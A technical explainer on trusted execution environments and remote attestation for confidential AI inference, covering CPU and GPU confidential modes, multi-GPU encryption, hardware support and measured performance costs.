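# Trusted Execution and Remote Attestation for Confidential AI Workloads on Distributed Hardware

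## What trusted execution and remote attestation do

Confidential computing is a set of hardware techniques that keep a computer's operator from reading or changing the data that software running on it is using. It has two parts. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area isolated by the hardware so that the rest of the machine, including the operator's software, should be unable to read or alter the code and data inside. Remote attestation lets a distant party check, before sending anything secret, that such an area exists and which software started in it. *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026), by the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body of chip makers, cloud providers and software developers, does not count isolation without attestation as confidential computing.

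### Three parties with reasons for distrust

Suppose a hospital wants a company's proprietary model to read its scans. The company keeps the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) secret, because anyone who has them has the model. The hospital owns no suitable GPUs, so it rents some from an operator with machines at three sites. *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), which sets out a common vocabulary for attestation from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), gives both machine learning models and health records as examples of what attestation can protect.

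The hospital fears that the operator's administrators will look at patient data during processing, and that the model company will keep or misuse it. The company fears for its weights, which the operator could copy out of memory and which the hospital, as the paying customer, might also want. The operator fears that a tenant's workload may contain malicious code that tries to break out into the host. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* includes this concern in its account of the same three-party relationship.

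Contracts forbid most of this, but a model builder cannot technically enforce them after the weights have left its own servers. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) describes Weight Custody Manifest, a standard that the company OPAQUE published to address this. Under the standard, weights stay encrypted until the receiving machine proves that it meets conditions the builder has signed. OPAQUE's Imran Siddique said that existing products, by contrast, protect "the customer from the model".

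Confidential computing directly addresses the hospital's and the company's fears about the operator. Whether it protects them from each other depends on the software they agree to run inside the TEE. The operator still relies on the ordinary virtual machine boundary for its own protection, and it can switch the machine off.

### Why encrypted data is exposed during computation

Encryption protects the hospital's scans on disk and on their way to the rented machine, but not while the model is processing them. An ordinary processor cannot compute useful results from encrypted numbers, so the scans and the model's weights must both be in memory unencrypted. On a conventional rented server, the hypervisor, the host software that creates and runs virtual machines, can read that memory. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, France's national cybersecurity agency,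 describes the provider's access to a customer's memory as unrestricted.

Homomorphic encryption allows computation on encrypted data, but its overhead makes it impractical for interactive use of models with billions of parameters. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) puts the overhead of such cryptographic methods at two to four orders of magnitude. *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (Confidential Computing Consortium, 2022) adds that a typical homomorphic scheme cannot by itself ensure that the machine performed the right operations.

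A TEE accepts that the data must be readable somewhere and makes that place small. ANSSI breaks the work into three steps:

1. The processor reads data from memory and decrypts it with a key specific to the workload.
2. The workload computes on the readable data inside the TEE, isolated from other code.
3. The processor encrypts the changed data again as it leaves the TEE for memory.

The memory encryption keys stay in hardware, where no software can reach them, however privileged. Isolation stops the hypervisor from reading unencrypted data inside the processor, while encryption ensures that anyone who copies the contents of the memory chips gets ciphertext. The Confidential Computing Consortium requires a trusted execution environment (TEE) to provide some assurance that outsiders cannot view the data, alter the data, or alter the code. For a hospital, protection against alteration matters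 as much as secrecy, because a tampered model could give a wrong diagnosis.

One gap remains, because the operator's software loads the virtual machine. Reshetova and Bilbao, in *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization*, part of the Linux kernel's documentation, write that the host supplies the firmware, the bootloader, the kernel and the kernel's command line. They treat all of it as untrusted until attestation establishes where it came from and that nobody has changed it. ANSSI notes that the starting image is also readable, because the processor needs unencrypted code to begin. The image therefore can't contain secrets, so the weights and the scans must be sent from outside later, and whoever sends them needs to know what is running in the virtual machine.

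### How a chip vouches for software

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number of fixed length. Changing one bit of the file changes the number, and nobody has a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. A measurement is a hash of the software or configuration that a machine has loaded. If the hospital knows the hash of the image it approved, it can compare the measurement with that hash. A value known in advance to be acceptable is called a reference value.

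The comparison is worthless if the operator can type in the expected number, so the chip signs its measurements with a private attestation key. The resulting digital signature is a value computed from the measurements and the key. Only the holder of the private key can produce it, but anyone can check it with the matching public key. To show that the key belongs to a real chip and not to a program imitating one, the chip's maker issues a certificate, a signed statement binding the public key to the device. Usually there is a chain of several certificates, in which each one certifies the key that signed the one before it. The chain ends in the maker's root certificate, which the checking party already holds.

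The hardware root of trust is the lowest layer of the system. Nothing beneath it can measure it, so others have to trust the manufacturer's account of it. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* describes the root of trust in Blackwell GPUs as a private signing key that is fused into the silicon during manufacture and never exposed to software or firmware. Trust is then built up in layers. In an example from Birkholz and colleagues, code in read-only memory measures the bootloader before starting it, and the bootloader does the same for the operating system kernel. Each layer must be unable to change what the layer below recorded about it.

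The trusted computing base is all the hardware, firmware and software that must behave correctly for the protection to hold. On an ordinary cloud machine, it includes the host's operating system and hypervisor, which confidential computing aims to exclude. The processor, its firmware and everything inside the TEE remain. For the hospital, the TEE contains a guest operating system, the program that serves the model, and the model company's own code. ANSSI warns that cloud providers often add their own firmware inside the TEE, so the customer's software and the operator's are less clearly separated in practice than in diagrams.

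### Attester, verifier and relying party

*RFC 9334*, an informational document rather than an Internet standard, gives the usual names for the roles in attestation. The attester is the machine that produces evidence, a signed report of its identity, firmware versions and measurements. The verifier compares the evidence with reference values and a policy. The relying party acts on the verifier's result. In the hospital case, each site has an attester. The company and the hospital are both relying parties, because the company must decide whether to send a decryption key and the hospital must decide whether to send scans.

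In its simplest form the exchange runs like this:

1. The verifier sends the machine a challenge, an unpredictable number that it uses only once.
2. The machine's trusted hardware gathers the measurements and signs them together with the challenge.
3. The verifier checks the signature and the certificate chain, confirms that its own challenge is in the report, and appraises the contents against its policy.
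4. The relying party receives the result and, if satisfied, sends the secret.

The challenge stops the operator from replaying an old report from when the machine ran different software. However, it shows only that the signature is recent. Birkholz and colleagues observe that the values in the report may be much older, such as measurements taken when the machine booted.

In the fourth step, the secret must reach the same machine that produced the evidence. In OPAQUE's design, the report therefore also covers a transport key belonging to the workload. A key broker, which releases decryption keys only to workloads whose evidence passes its policy, encrypts the weights' key so that only that workload can decrypt it.

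In what the IETF document calls the passport model, the machine sends its evidence to the verifier, receives a signed result, and presents that result to any relying party that asks. In the background-check model, the relying party receives the evidence and forwards it to a verifier it chooses. With the passport model, one appraisal could serve both the hospital and the company, provided both trust the same verifier. If the operator of the machines also runs the verifier, both still have to trust the operator.

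### From security chips to confidential GPUs

Attestation is older than the isolation it now accompanies. The Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a security component that protects keys and signs records of how a computer started. Other components measure the computer and send it the results, and it cannot run arbitrary programs. According to the Consortium's comparison, a typical TPM protects the confidentiality and integrity of keys only, so a hospital's scans would still be readable in ordinary memory.

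Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), which reached processors in 2015, let a programmer split an application in two and run the sensitive part in an enclave, a region of memory that the operating system cannot access. This keeps the trusted computing base small. But splitting existing applications is laborious, and ANSSI also lists poor performance on memory-intensive work and the lack of GPU support among the reasons the industry looked for alternatives.

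The industry settled on the confidential virtual machine, a whole virtual machine run inside a TEE. AMD introduced this approach with Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV), whose current version is SEV-SNP. Intel followed with Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), and Arm with its Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA). Each virtual machine gets its own memory key, and existing applications run without changes to their source code. The drawback is a larger trusted computing base, because it includes an entire guest operating system.

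None of this covered the GPU, the chip on which a large model runs. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security analysis of NVIDIA's system by Gu, Valdez and colleagues, explains why a GPU is harder to accommodate than a disk or a network card. Software can encrypt data before sending it to a disk, which only stores it, but a GPU has to compute on the data and so needs it in readable form in its own memory. The link between processor and GPU is also open to snooping and tampering. Academic researchers had designed protections for GPUs, but they could not modify commercial hardware, and the Graviton team could test its design only in emulation.

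NVIDIA's H100 was the first confidential GPU on the market. It extends the TEE of a confidential virtual machine to the GPU's own memory and links. NVIDIA opened the feature to early users in July 2023 and later made it generally available for single GPUs; McDowell (2024), in *NVIDIA H100 Confidential Computing*, dates general availability to the last week of April 2024. The H100 needs a host processor with SEV-SNP or TDX, and its protection also depends on the security of the confidential virtual machine. Gu and colleagues explain that the virtual machine holds all the sensitive code and data before passing them to the GPU and has full rights to configure the GPU, so an attacker who breaks into the virtual machine has in effect broken the GPU's protection too.

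Later hardware widened the protected area. NVIDIA's HGX B200 and B300 systems support confidential computing across up to eight GPUs. Vera Rubin NVL72 joins 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in what NVIDIA presents as the first rack-scale TEE. VentureBeat reported from its announcement at the 2026 CES trade show that the system encrypts every bus between these processors. Adoption is harder to judge, but Forough and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by the market researcher IDC in which 18% of organisations had confidential computing in production and another 57% were testing or piloting it.

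### What the evidence claims

An attestation report that passes appraisal supports only the claim that software with the reported hashes started on a genuine chip of the stated type, with the stated firmware and with protection switched on. People who buy "confidential" services often think it shows more than that.

According to the Consortium's 2026 paper, measurements mainly describe the state at launch, and attestation will not detect a successful exploit afterwards. NVIDIA describes the attestation handshake as typically a single event at start-up. Once somebody has found a flaw, attestation can identify machines still running the vulnerable version so that they can be refused.

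A matching hash also identifies the software without showing that it is safe. If the model company's serving program logged every scan and sent the log to the company, it would still produce the expected measurement at all three sites, and the hospital's scans would leak from a genuine TEE. To rule this out, someone the hospital trusts has to read the code, confirm that the measured image was built from it, and restrict where the program can send data. The same limit applies to accidental flaws, and NVIDIA lists application vulnerabilities among the things its architecture does not protect against.

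An attestation report on the chip alone shows only that a TEE "somewhere" generated it, ANSSI notes, so the report must also include a measurement of the workload. Even then, the manufacturer's certificate covers every chip of the same model, so it does not show the hospital whether a chip is in the building it is paying for. Birkholz and colleagues give the similar example of an enterprise that wants to admit only the laptops it owns, not every healthy laptop from the same factory. If an attacker has extracted an attestation key, by physical attack on a chip or otherwise, signatures made with that key are still valid. According to Help Net Security's report on OPAQUE's standard, no check of the signature can distinguish them from legitimate ones.

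The Consortium's stated goal for protection against the operator is modest. It aims to make an attack through the machine's owner not "economically or logically viable", which depends on who the owner is and what the data are worth. ANSSI concludes that the technology is not secure enough against a hostile administrator who mounts targeted, active attacks. It advises customers with that worry to use a provider they trust or dedicated hardware under physical control, but still recommends confidential virtual machines as an added layer of defence. This seems about right for the hospital, since the technology protects well against a curious administrator or a compromised hypervisor but less well against an operator determined to attack this particular model.

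Trusted execution does not guarantee availability. The host still controls processor time, memory and network bandwidth and can withdraw any of them at any moment, so Reshetova and Bilbao leave denial of service out of their threat model. An operator who cannot read the scans can still refuse to start the machine or stop it halfway through a job. If the readings are urgent, the hospital needs spare capacity at another site, preferably under a different operator, and needs to check that site's attestation evidence in advance.

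## Choosing processors and GPUs that can protect a workload

A confidential GPU usually depends on a confidential virtual machine, so the choice of hardware starts with the processor. The hospital's operator might have AMD servers at one site and Intel servers at another. Both can protect the virtual machine from the hypervisor, but in different ways, and the hospital has to trust different components in each.

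A hypervisor normally decides which physical memory each virtual machine gets by using page tables, which translate the addresses a virtual machine uses into locations in the memory chips. Even if encryption prevents the hypervisor from reading a page of memory, it could still swap that page for another, and the model would then compute on the wrong numbers. AMD, Intel and Arm all let the hypervisor keep allocating memory, but add a check that it should be unable to bypass.

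### How the processor keeps the hypervisor out

AMD's SEV-SNP checks memory access against the Reverse Map Table, a single table for the whole machine. Each entry records which virtual machine owns a page and the address where the page belongs in that virtual machine's memory. The hypervisor still writes the ordinary page tables, but the processor compares them with the Reverse Map Table and refuses access if they disagree. The hypervisor cannot write to a page that a virtual machine owns, and if it reads one it gets ciphertext.

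To hand over a memory page, the hypervisor assigns it to the virtual machine, which must then accept it. If the hypervisor later changes the assignment, the processor cancels the acceptance, and the virtual machine gets an error the next time it accesses that address. This works only if the guest operating system tracks which addresses it has accepted, because accepting the same address twice could leave two different pages mapped to that address.

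The AMD Secure Processor, a security co-processor on the same chip, generates the memory keys, measures the virtual machine's starting contents and signs the evidence. The tenant therefore has to trust AMD's silicon and the co-processor's firmware. Researchers have attacked how this firmware sets up the Reverse Map Table, which is one reason to keep the firmware up to date.

Intel's TDX puts a program called the TDX module, which Intel writes and signs, between the hypervisor and the virtual machine. The module runs on the main processor cores, in a special mode and from a region of memory that the hypervisor cannot access. The hypervisor has to call the module to create a confidential virtual machine, give it memory or run it.

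The module keeps the page tables for private memory encrypted with the virtual machine's own key, so the hypervisor can neither read nor edit them. The hypervisor can only request a change, which the module refuses if the page already has another owner. The hypervisor does control a second set of page tables, for memory that the virtual machine has marked as shared, for example to send network traffic. The tenant has to trust both the module and Intel's silicon. The tenant also has to trust SGX, Intel's older enclave technology, because an SGX enclave signs the evidence.

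Arm's CCA calls its confidential virtual machines realms. The machine's most privileged firmware maintains a table recording whether each page of physical memory belongs to the realms or to the ordinary system, and the processor enforces it by blocking the hypervisor from realm pages. A separate program, the Realm Management Monitor, manages each realm's page tables, much as the TDX module does on Intel. Arm licenses its designs to other companies, so the tenant has to trust whichever company built the chip and supplied its firmware and attestation key.

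AMD's EPYC server processors have supported SEV-SNP since the third generation in 2021. Intel first offered TDX through selected cloud providers, then more widely with its fifth-generation Xeon processors. CCA is only now reaching servers, and Microsoft announced in November 2025 that its Cobalt 200 processor supports it. For a GPU workload today, the practical choice is mostly between AMD and Intel, and neither has a clear lead in security. Gu and colleagues list published attacks on both and note that the fixes depend on timely firmware and microcode updates. An operator's record of installing those updates is probably a better guide to security than the architecture diagrams.

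### Starting the GPU in confidential mode

NVIDIA publishes only high-level descriptions of how its confidential GPUs work. Gu and colleagues, at IBM Research and Ohio State University, reconstructed the rest from three sources. They added logging to NVIDIA's open-source kernel driver, which runs in the virtual machine and controls the GPU, intercepted calls from NVIDIA's closed libraries, and compared what they saw with NVIDIA's patents. Their server had eight H100s, but its software did not yet support confidential mode across several GPUs, so they tested a single H100 attached to one virtual machine.

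Three small processors inside the GPU do most of the security work. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) checks firmware early in the start-up. The GPU System Processor (GSP) runs the software that initialises the GPU and manages its resources. The Secure Processor (SEC2) verifies and decrypts incoming commands and data. The start-up, which ensures that only firmware signed by NVIDIA runs, goes as follows:

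1. Code in the FSP's read-only memory checks the FSP's firmware. On boards with a separate security chip, that chip checks it too.
2. The driver puts the GSP's firmware in ordinary, unprotected memory and sends the FSP its location, hashes and signatures.
3. The FSP copies the first part of this firmware into the GPU, verifies the signature and lets it run.
4. That first part copies in the main control program, verifies it and starts it.
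5. The GSP starts SEC2.

The operator can access the firmware in step 2 but gains nothing by changing it, because the GPU verifies its own earlier copy.

The GPU then closes off most of its memory as a Compute Protected Region. On an ordinary server, the host can read and write the GPU's memory and its control registers, the small storage locations that hold its settings. Confidential mode blocks the host from the protected region and from most of the registers. To test this, Gu and colleagues read the H100's entire 16-megabyte register window, about 4.2 million reads. In ordinary mode, 7.94% of the reads returned a non-zero value, compared with 0.02%, or 1,042 reads, in confidential mode. NVIDIA does not document most of those remaining registers, so the researchers could not say whether they matter and asked the company why it leaves them open.

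An attacker could also reach a workload through server maintenance tools. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) states that confidential mode disables the GPU's hardware debugging port and limits remote management to basic health information. It also switches off the performance counters, from which an observer might infer what the GPU is doing. A separate developer mode keeps the encryption but makes the counters readable again, so the hospital should refuse to send scans to a GPU in that mode.

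Data inside the protected region of GPU memory is unencrypted, so access controls have to protect it from software. Protection against someone with physical access relies on the memory chips being in the same sealed package as the GPU. NVIDIA's threat model covers devices that tap the PCIe connection between the processor and GPU, but excludes sophisticated physical attacks such as opening the package.

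### Moving data across an untrusted connection

Before exchanging confidential data, the driver and the GPU agree on a master secret using the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry standard for authenticating devices and setting up encrypted sessions. They then derive the working keys from this secret. Gu and colleagues counted six keys for the GSP, six for SEC2 and 32 for the copy engines, the hardware that moves bulk data in and out of the GPU. Each of an H100's eight logical copy engines has four keys, because ordinary programs and the kernel driver each use a separate key for each direction of transfer.

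The H100 cannot read the virtual machine's private memory directly. Data has to pass through a staging buffer, an area of memory that the virtual machine, the GPU and the hypervisor can all access. NVIDIA calls it a bounce buffer. The model company's weights would travel like this:

1. Software in the virtual machine encrypts the weights in private memory and writes the ciphertext to the staging buffer.
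2. A copy engine fetches the ciphertext over PCIe.
3. The copy engine checks that nobody has altered it and decrypts it into the protected region.

Results return by the same path in reverse. Once a compute engine has used the protected region, the GPU blocks that engine from any memory outside the region, so a faulty program cannot write the hospital's scans where the host could read them.

The encryption is AES-GCM with 256-bit keys. It attaches a tag to each message so the receiver can detect changes. Each side also keeps a counter that advances with every message. If the operator records a message and sends it again, the counters no longer match and decryption fails. The keys need replacing before the counter values run out. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that NVIDIA's software rotates them automatically, but NVIDIA's August 2025 driver notes listed key rotation as unsupported in the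 first confidential mode for the B200, a GPU from the newer Blackwell generation.

Gu and colleagues inferred some of the steps for moving the weights by considering what would need protection, because CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for running programs on its GPUs, handles the model's data through closed libraries. They could see those libraries fetch keys and call encryption functions, but could not follow the data all the way. They rated the security of this path as unknown. They examined five other paths between processor and GPU in more detail and found that some control information crosses unencrypted.

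NVIDIA's own accounts also conflict about which part of the GPU switches on confidential mode and produces the GPU's evidence. In a company talk it was the FSP, but in the patents it is SEC2. Gu and colleagues consider the difference unimportant for security, since both are inside the trusted part of the GPU. I think the closed libraries matter more, because the model weights and scans pass through them.

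The hospital can check that the GPU is genuine and runs NVIDIA's firmware, but it has to trust NVIDIA about much of what that firmware and those libraries do.

### Protecting several GPUs at once

A model with 400 billion parameters at one byte each needs 400 gigabytes for its weights alone. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model would need at least five. These GPUs would constantly exchange intermediate results over NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between GPUs, and through the switches that join the links.

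NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs, which include the H100 and H200, support a mode called Protected PCIe that assigns all eight GPUs in a server and their four switches to one confidential virtual machine. NVIDIA extended attestation to cover the switches as well as the GPUs. The mode encrypts traffic between the processor and the GPUs, but leaves NVLink traffic between GPUs unencrypted to improve performance. It still keeps out the hypervisor and other tenants, but someone who could tap the NVLink connections might read or alter data passing between GPUs.

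Blackwell GPUs have dedicated hardware for encrypting NVLink, which runs at close to the link's full speed according to a reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*. Software support came later. In August 2025, the confidential mode that NVIDIA declared generally available for the B200 allowed only one GPU per virtual machine. A forum user who tried eight found that NVLink did not appear, but a later post confirmed that eight B200s worked with the 590 driver. In March 2026, the cloud company Corvex (2026) announced a production deployment on B200 servers with Intel TDX and encrypted NVLink. A buyer should ask which driver and firmware the operator runs, because support for encrypted NVLink depends on them as well as on the chip.

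The Rubin generation extends protection to the whole Vera Rubin NVL72 rack, which NVIDIA describes as a single security domain. NVIDIA makes both the rack's GPUs and its Vera processors, so the hospital would depend on one company rather than the two it would depend on with an AMD or Intel server. The evidence also becomes more complicated. An NVIDIA talk at the CC Summit (2026) identified a distinct challenge in attesting dozens of GPUs, processors and switches as one system.

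### Giving the GPU direct access to private memory

Staging buffers require an extra copy and a round of software encryption for every transfer. Programmers also have to decide which data needs protection and may miss some. Trusted device access would remove the buffers by letting an approved GPU read and write the virtual machine's private memory directly.

Three standards protect the connection between a virtual machine and a GPU. SPDM authenticates the GPU, Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) encrypts the PCIe link in hardware, and the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) governs how the virtual machine admits a device and later releases it. Intel's TDX Connect and AMD's SEV-TIO provide the processor support. A trusted component on the host checks the GPU's identity and measurements and passes the evidence to the virtual machine, which makes the final decision on whether to admit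 the GPU. The processor then enforces which private pages the GPU may use. Intel does this through the TDX module, while AMD records each device's security status in a protected table.

The drawback of direct access is that the GPU joins the trusted computing base for the virtual machine's own memory. A compromised GPU can expose whatever the virtual machine sends it through staging buffers. Direct access could also let it reach private memory that the virtual machine never meant to send, though only within the limits the processor enforces.

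The processor, the GPU, any PCIe switch between them, the firmware and the driver must all support direct access. NVIDIA's August 2025 white paper describes it both as an option for Blackwell on compatible systems and as a future feature. Gu and colleagues found from the 590 driver's release notes that Hopper and Blackwell still supported only staging buffers. They add that Linux gained its first support for PCIe link encryption and device authentication in version 6.19, released in February 2026. NVIDIA's later driver notes, *Version 595.91.07(Linux)/596.86(Windows)*, still include a fix for modes that use staging buffers. Buyers should plan for staging buffers unless an operator can demonstrate direct access on the exact system it is offering.

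### Checking what is supported now

NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* covers confidential containers, which are packaged applications that each run inside a small confidential virtual machine. It lists these GPUs:

- H100 and H200, either singly or as a group in Protected PCIe mode
- B200, singly or as a group
- RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition, singly

The supported processors are AMD's Milan and Genoa generations and Intel's Emerald Rapids and Granite Rapids. The list includes no Arm processors and omits the B300 GPU, although NVIDIA announced confidential computing for the B300 in July 2026. A GPU that supports confidential computing may therefore not be supported in a particular software setup.

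In this setup, every GPU on a host must be in confidential mode and assigned to the same virtual machine, so an operator cannot reserve two GPUs in a server for the hospital and rent out the other six as ordinary ones. Smaller rentals may be available elsewhere. IT-Online's *Nvidid, Google Cloud partner on agentic and physical AI* (2026) reported a preview of confidential virtual machines with RTX PRO 6000 GPUs on Google Cloud.

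These lists go out of date quickly. NVIDIA's *Hardware (Host) and Platform Software Requirements* warns readers to treat its configuration as a snapshot and to check the current compatibility matrix. A Blackwell GPU also does not guarantee support for confidential computing. A reply in the forum thread *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10* confirms that NVIDIA's small DGX Spark computer lacks it, despite having a Blackwell GPU.

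Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026) reported that NVIDIA launched Confidential Bare Metal in October 2026. This option lets a model developer run its own software on a dedicated server in someone else's data centre, and it does not use a confidential virtual machine to exclude the host's software. At the same time, NVIDIA extended confidential computing to the Grace Blackwell NVL72 rack and to eight-GPU Rubin systems with x86 processors, the type AMD and Intel make.

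For bare-metal servers, NVIDIA's documentation places the infrastructure owner outside the trust boundary but keeps the tenant's host software and administrators inside it. If the model company rented such a server, its weights would be protected from the operator, but the hospital's scans would not be protected from the model company's administrators. If the hospital distrusts both the operator and the model company, a confidential virtual machine or container running software the hospital has approved is the better choice.

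### Accelerators from other makers

Other chips can run large models, but they may not offer the same protection as NVIDIA's GPUs. AMD's Instinct GPUs have no established equivalent of NVIDIA's confidential mode, and attaching one to an SEV-SNP virtual machine does not make the GPU confidential. SEV-TIO prepares AMD's processors to admit a trusted device, but the GPU would still need its own protected memory, attestation key and supported software.

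Google's TPUs, the AI chips it designs for its own data centres, do not yet support confidential computing, according to the blogger elsiejang1 in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*. That post is weak evidence on its own, so a customer renting a TPU should ask Google for a signed report covering the TPU itself before relying on it to protect a workload.

Amazon relies on its Nitro system to protect workloads on its Trainium and Inferentia chips. Nitro moves much of the work of running virtual machines onto separate hardware, and Amazon designed it so that its own staff cannot log in. This may protect well against a curious administrator, but the tenant still has to trust Amazon's hypervisor, and a TEE is meant to remove that need. Amazon itself also vouches for the system. Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's isolated environments for sensitive code, cannot use an attached accelerator.

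These gaps matter most to companies that run a model on several kinds of hardware. As elsiejang1 points out, Anthropic uses Trainium, Inferentia, TPUs and NVIDIA GPUs, and weights are only as safe as the least secure place they run. If the model company in the hospital's case did the same, encrypting NVLink at one site would not protect a copy of the weights on an unprotected accelerator at another.

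The table compares the main options for a workload that must keep out the host's operator. "CPU maker" means AMD or Intel.

| Hardware | Protected memory | Protected links | GPUs in one protected system | Who signs the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEV-SNP or TDX without a GPU | Virtual machine | None to an accelerator | 0 | CPU maker |
| Arm CCA without a GPU | Realm | None to an accelerator | 0 | Maker of the Arm-based chip |
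| H100 or H200, single | Virtual machine and GPU | Processor to GPU | 1 | CPU maker and NVIDIA |
| H100 or H200, Protected PCIe | Virtual machine and GPUs | Processor to GPU; NVLink unencrypted | 8 | CPU maker and NVIDIA |
| RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell | Virtual machine and GPU | Processor to GPU | 1 | CPU maker and NVIDIA |
| HGX B200 or B300 | Virtual machine and GPUs | Processor to GPU, and NVLink | Up to 8 | CPU maker and NVIDIA |
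| Vera Rubin NVL72 | Processors and GPUs across the rack | Processor to GPU, and NVLink | 72 | NVIDIA |
| AMD Instinct, Google TPU, AWS Trainium | No established equivalent for the accelerator | No established equivalent | None | No established equivalent from the accelerator |

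## Estimating what the protection costs in speed

A confidential GPU computes about as fast as an ordinary one, but its communication is slower. This includes receiving commands, copying data in and out, and exchanging data with other GPUs. A well-configured system typically loses 1 to 3% of its speed when running a model. With unsuitable software, the same hardware can lose more than a third. The hospital needs a realistic estimate of this loss to know how many GPUs to rent.

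### A controlled comparison on one server

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, tested a server with eight B200 GPUs and Intel processors. They ran each workload in an ordinary virtual machine and again in a TDX confidential virtual machine with the GPUs in confidential mode, keeping the host, disks, model files and GPUs the same. An early run without these controls showed a 16% loss on a workload whose actual loss was 2%, because previous programs had left the GPU in a bad state. After that, they rebooted before every run.

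The authors' company, Confidential.ai, sells confidential inference (running trained models for customers), so it benefits from a low figure for the slowdown. The paired design limits how far this could bias a measurement, but the authors still chose which models and settings to present as typical. They did not measure how long attestation and starting the virtual machine take.

### The charge for each command

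A language model first processes the whole prompt in one large calculation, called prefill. It then produces the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, which is called decoding. Each decoding step consists of many small calculations, and the CPU sends the GPU a command to start each one.

In confidential mode these commands cross an encrypted channel. Asad and Grunseid measured 3.45 microseconds per command in ordinary mode and 15.7 in confidential mode, a difference of about 12. They then wrote a test program that imitates decoding in a 36-layer model and sends 181 commands per step. A step took 2.64 milliseconds in ordinary mode and 6.36 in confidential mode, so confidential mode added 3.7 milliseconds. The charge per command explains some 2.2 of them:

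181 commands × 12.25 microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds

Asad and Grunseid do not break down the other 1.5 milliseconds, but their next test suggests where it comes from. They captured the entire step as a CUDA graph, which records a fixed series of commands so that the processor can start the whole series with one command. The step then took 2.50 milliseconds without protection and 2.59 with it, and the slowdown fell from 2.41 times to 1.04 times. Since the graph removed nearly all the added time, the unexplained part probably also comes from sending commands. That would put the added time in this test nearer 20 microseconds per command. Asad and Grunseid treat 12 as a minimum, and they measured about 31 with eight GPUs in one protected group.

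Real serving software rarely captures a whole step in one graph. vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, splits the graph at every attention layer and still sends about 185 commands per step. On a 9-billion-parameter model, confidential mode cut vLLM's output by a third, from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens per second. Asad and Grunseid present the added 2.28 milliseconds per step as an exact match for 185 commands at 12 microseconds each. The match is less convincing than it looks, because the same delay per command explained only 60% of the added time in their own test program.

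In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) attribute the slowdown to small copies into GPU memory instead. They work for Phala, another confidential computing company, and profiled vLLM on a B300. These copies accounted for nearly all the added time, and protection lengthened each one from 32 to 1,389 microseconds. Sending commands individually slowed protected and unprotected runs equally, so they ruled out a delay on each command as the cause. Most of their B300 figures come from single runs. The two teams also used different GPUs and models, so both could be right about their own systems. Either way, it helps to communicate with the GPU less often and do more work each time.

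### Waiting for each token

After each decoding step, the processor copies the new token back from the GPU. Serving software normally prepares the next step while this copy is running. In confidential mode, the copy goes through the staging buffer and the software has to wait for it to finish, which leaves the GPU idle between steps. Asad and Grunseid found that this reduced throughput by 34 to 39% when they ran the small model Qwen3-8B on unmodified SGLang, another serving program.

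A patch addresses this by having a separate worker thread wait for the copy while the main program continues. With this patch and CUDA graphs, a 72-billion-parameter model on one B200 lost less than 1% of its speed at 1 to 32 simultaneous requests. Across ten combinations of prompt and answer length, the median loss was 1.2% and the worst 6.5%.

Yin and Wang tried a simpler change, turning off vLLM's asynchronous scheduling, which is meant to overlap the copy with the next step. On a B300, this raised confidential throughput from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second, compared with 4,522 in ordinary mode. On an H200 it made almost no difference, so operators should test the setting on the GPUs they use.

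Asad and Grunseid's conclusion that confidential mode does not affect energy use is true only of power draw. In the worst Qwen3-8B run, the GPU's power draw fell from 687 to 543 watts because it was often idle, but its output fell by 39%, so it used about 29% more energy per token.

### Traffic between GPUs

On the B200 server, encrypting NVLink reduced bandwidth for direct transfers by 11 to 18% and raised the delay for a small write from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. For operations that combine results from all the GPUs, Asad and Grunseid report a 10% loss of bandwidth, although their figures show a drop from 185 to 156 gigabytes per second, which is 16%.

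Encryption may not be the main reason for the delay. In *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, Verma and Drean (2026) found that each small exchange took 10 to 15 microseconds longer on Blackwell and 9 to 13 microseconds longer on Hopper, even though NVLink traffic is unencrypted on Hopper. They suspect a fixed set-up time in NVIDIA's firmware. Their company, Tinfoil, sells confidential inference.

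Larger batches spread the delay per command over more work, but they also create more traffic between GPUs. An operator can change that traffic mainly by dividing the model differently. Tensor parallelism splits every layer across the GPUs, which must then combine their results after each layer. Asad and Grunseid tested MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion parameters. Protection slowed it by about 3% when they split each layer across eight GPUs and by 1.5% across four, and the four GPUs delivered 94% of the throughput of eight. If the model fits on four GPUs, the hospital would do better to run two copies on four GPUs each than one copy on eight.

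These tests used prompts of 1,024 tokens and answers of 2,048. With answers of 256 tokens, the loss on eight GPUs rose to 14%, because prefill, which moves the most data between GPUs, took up more of the total time. A model that reads a scan and returns a short finding would probably be closer to this case.

### Why published figures differ

| Workload | GPU | Throughput lost | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
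| 229-billion-parameter model, well configured | B200 | 1.5% on four GPUs, about 3% on eight | Asad and Grunseid |
| 397-billion-parameter model, patched SGLang | B300 | 1.0–7.5% | NVIDIA |
| 7- and 30-billion-parameter models | H100 | 15.0% and 17.5% | Wang and colleagues |
| 8-billion-parameter model, unpatched SGLang | B200 | 34–39% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Training on eight GPUs | B200 | 10–13% | Asad and Grunseid |
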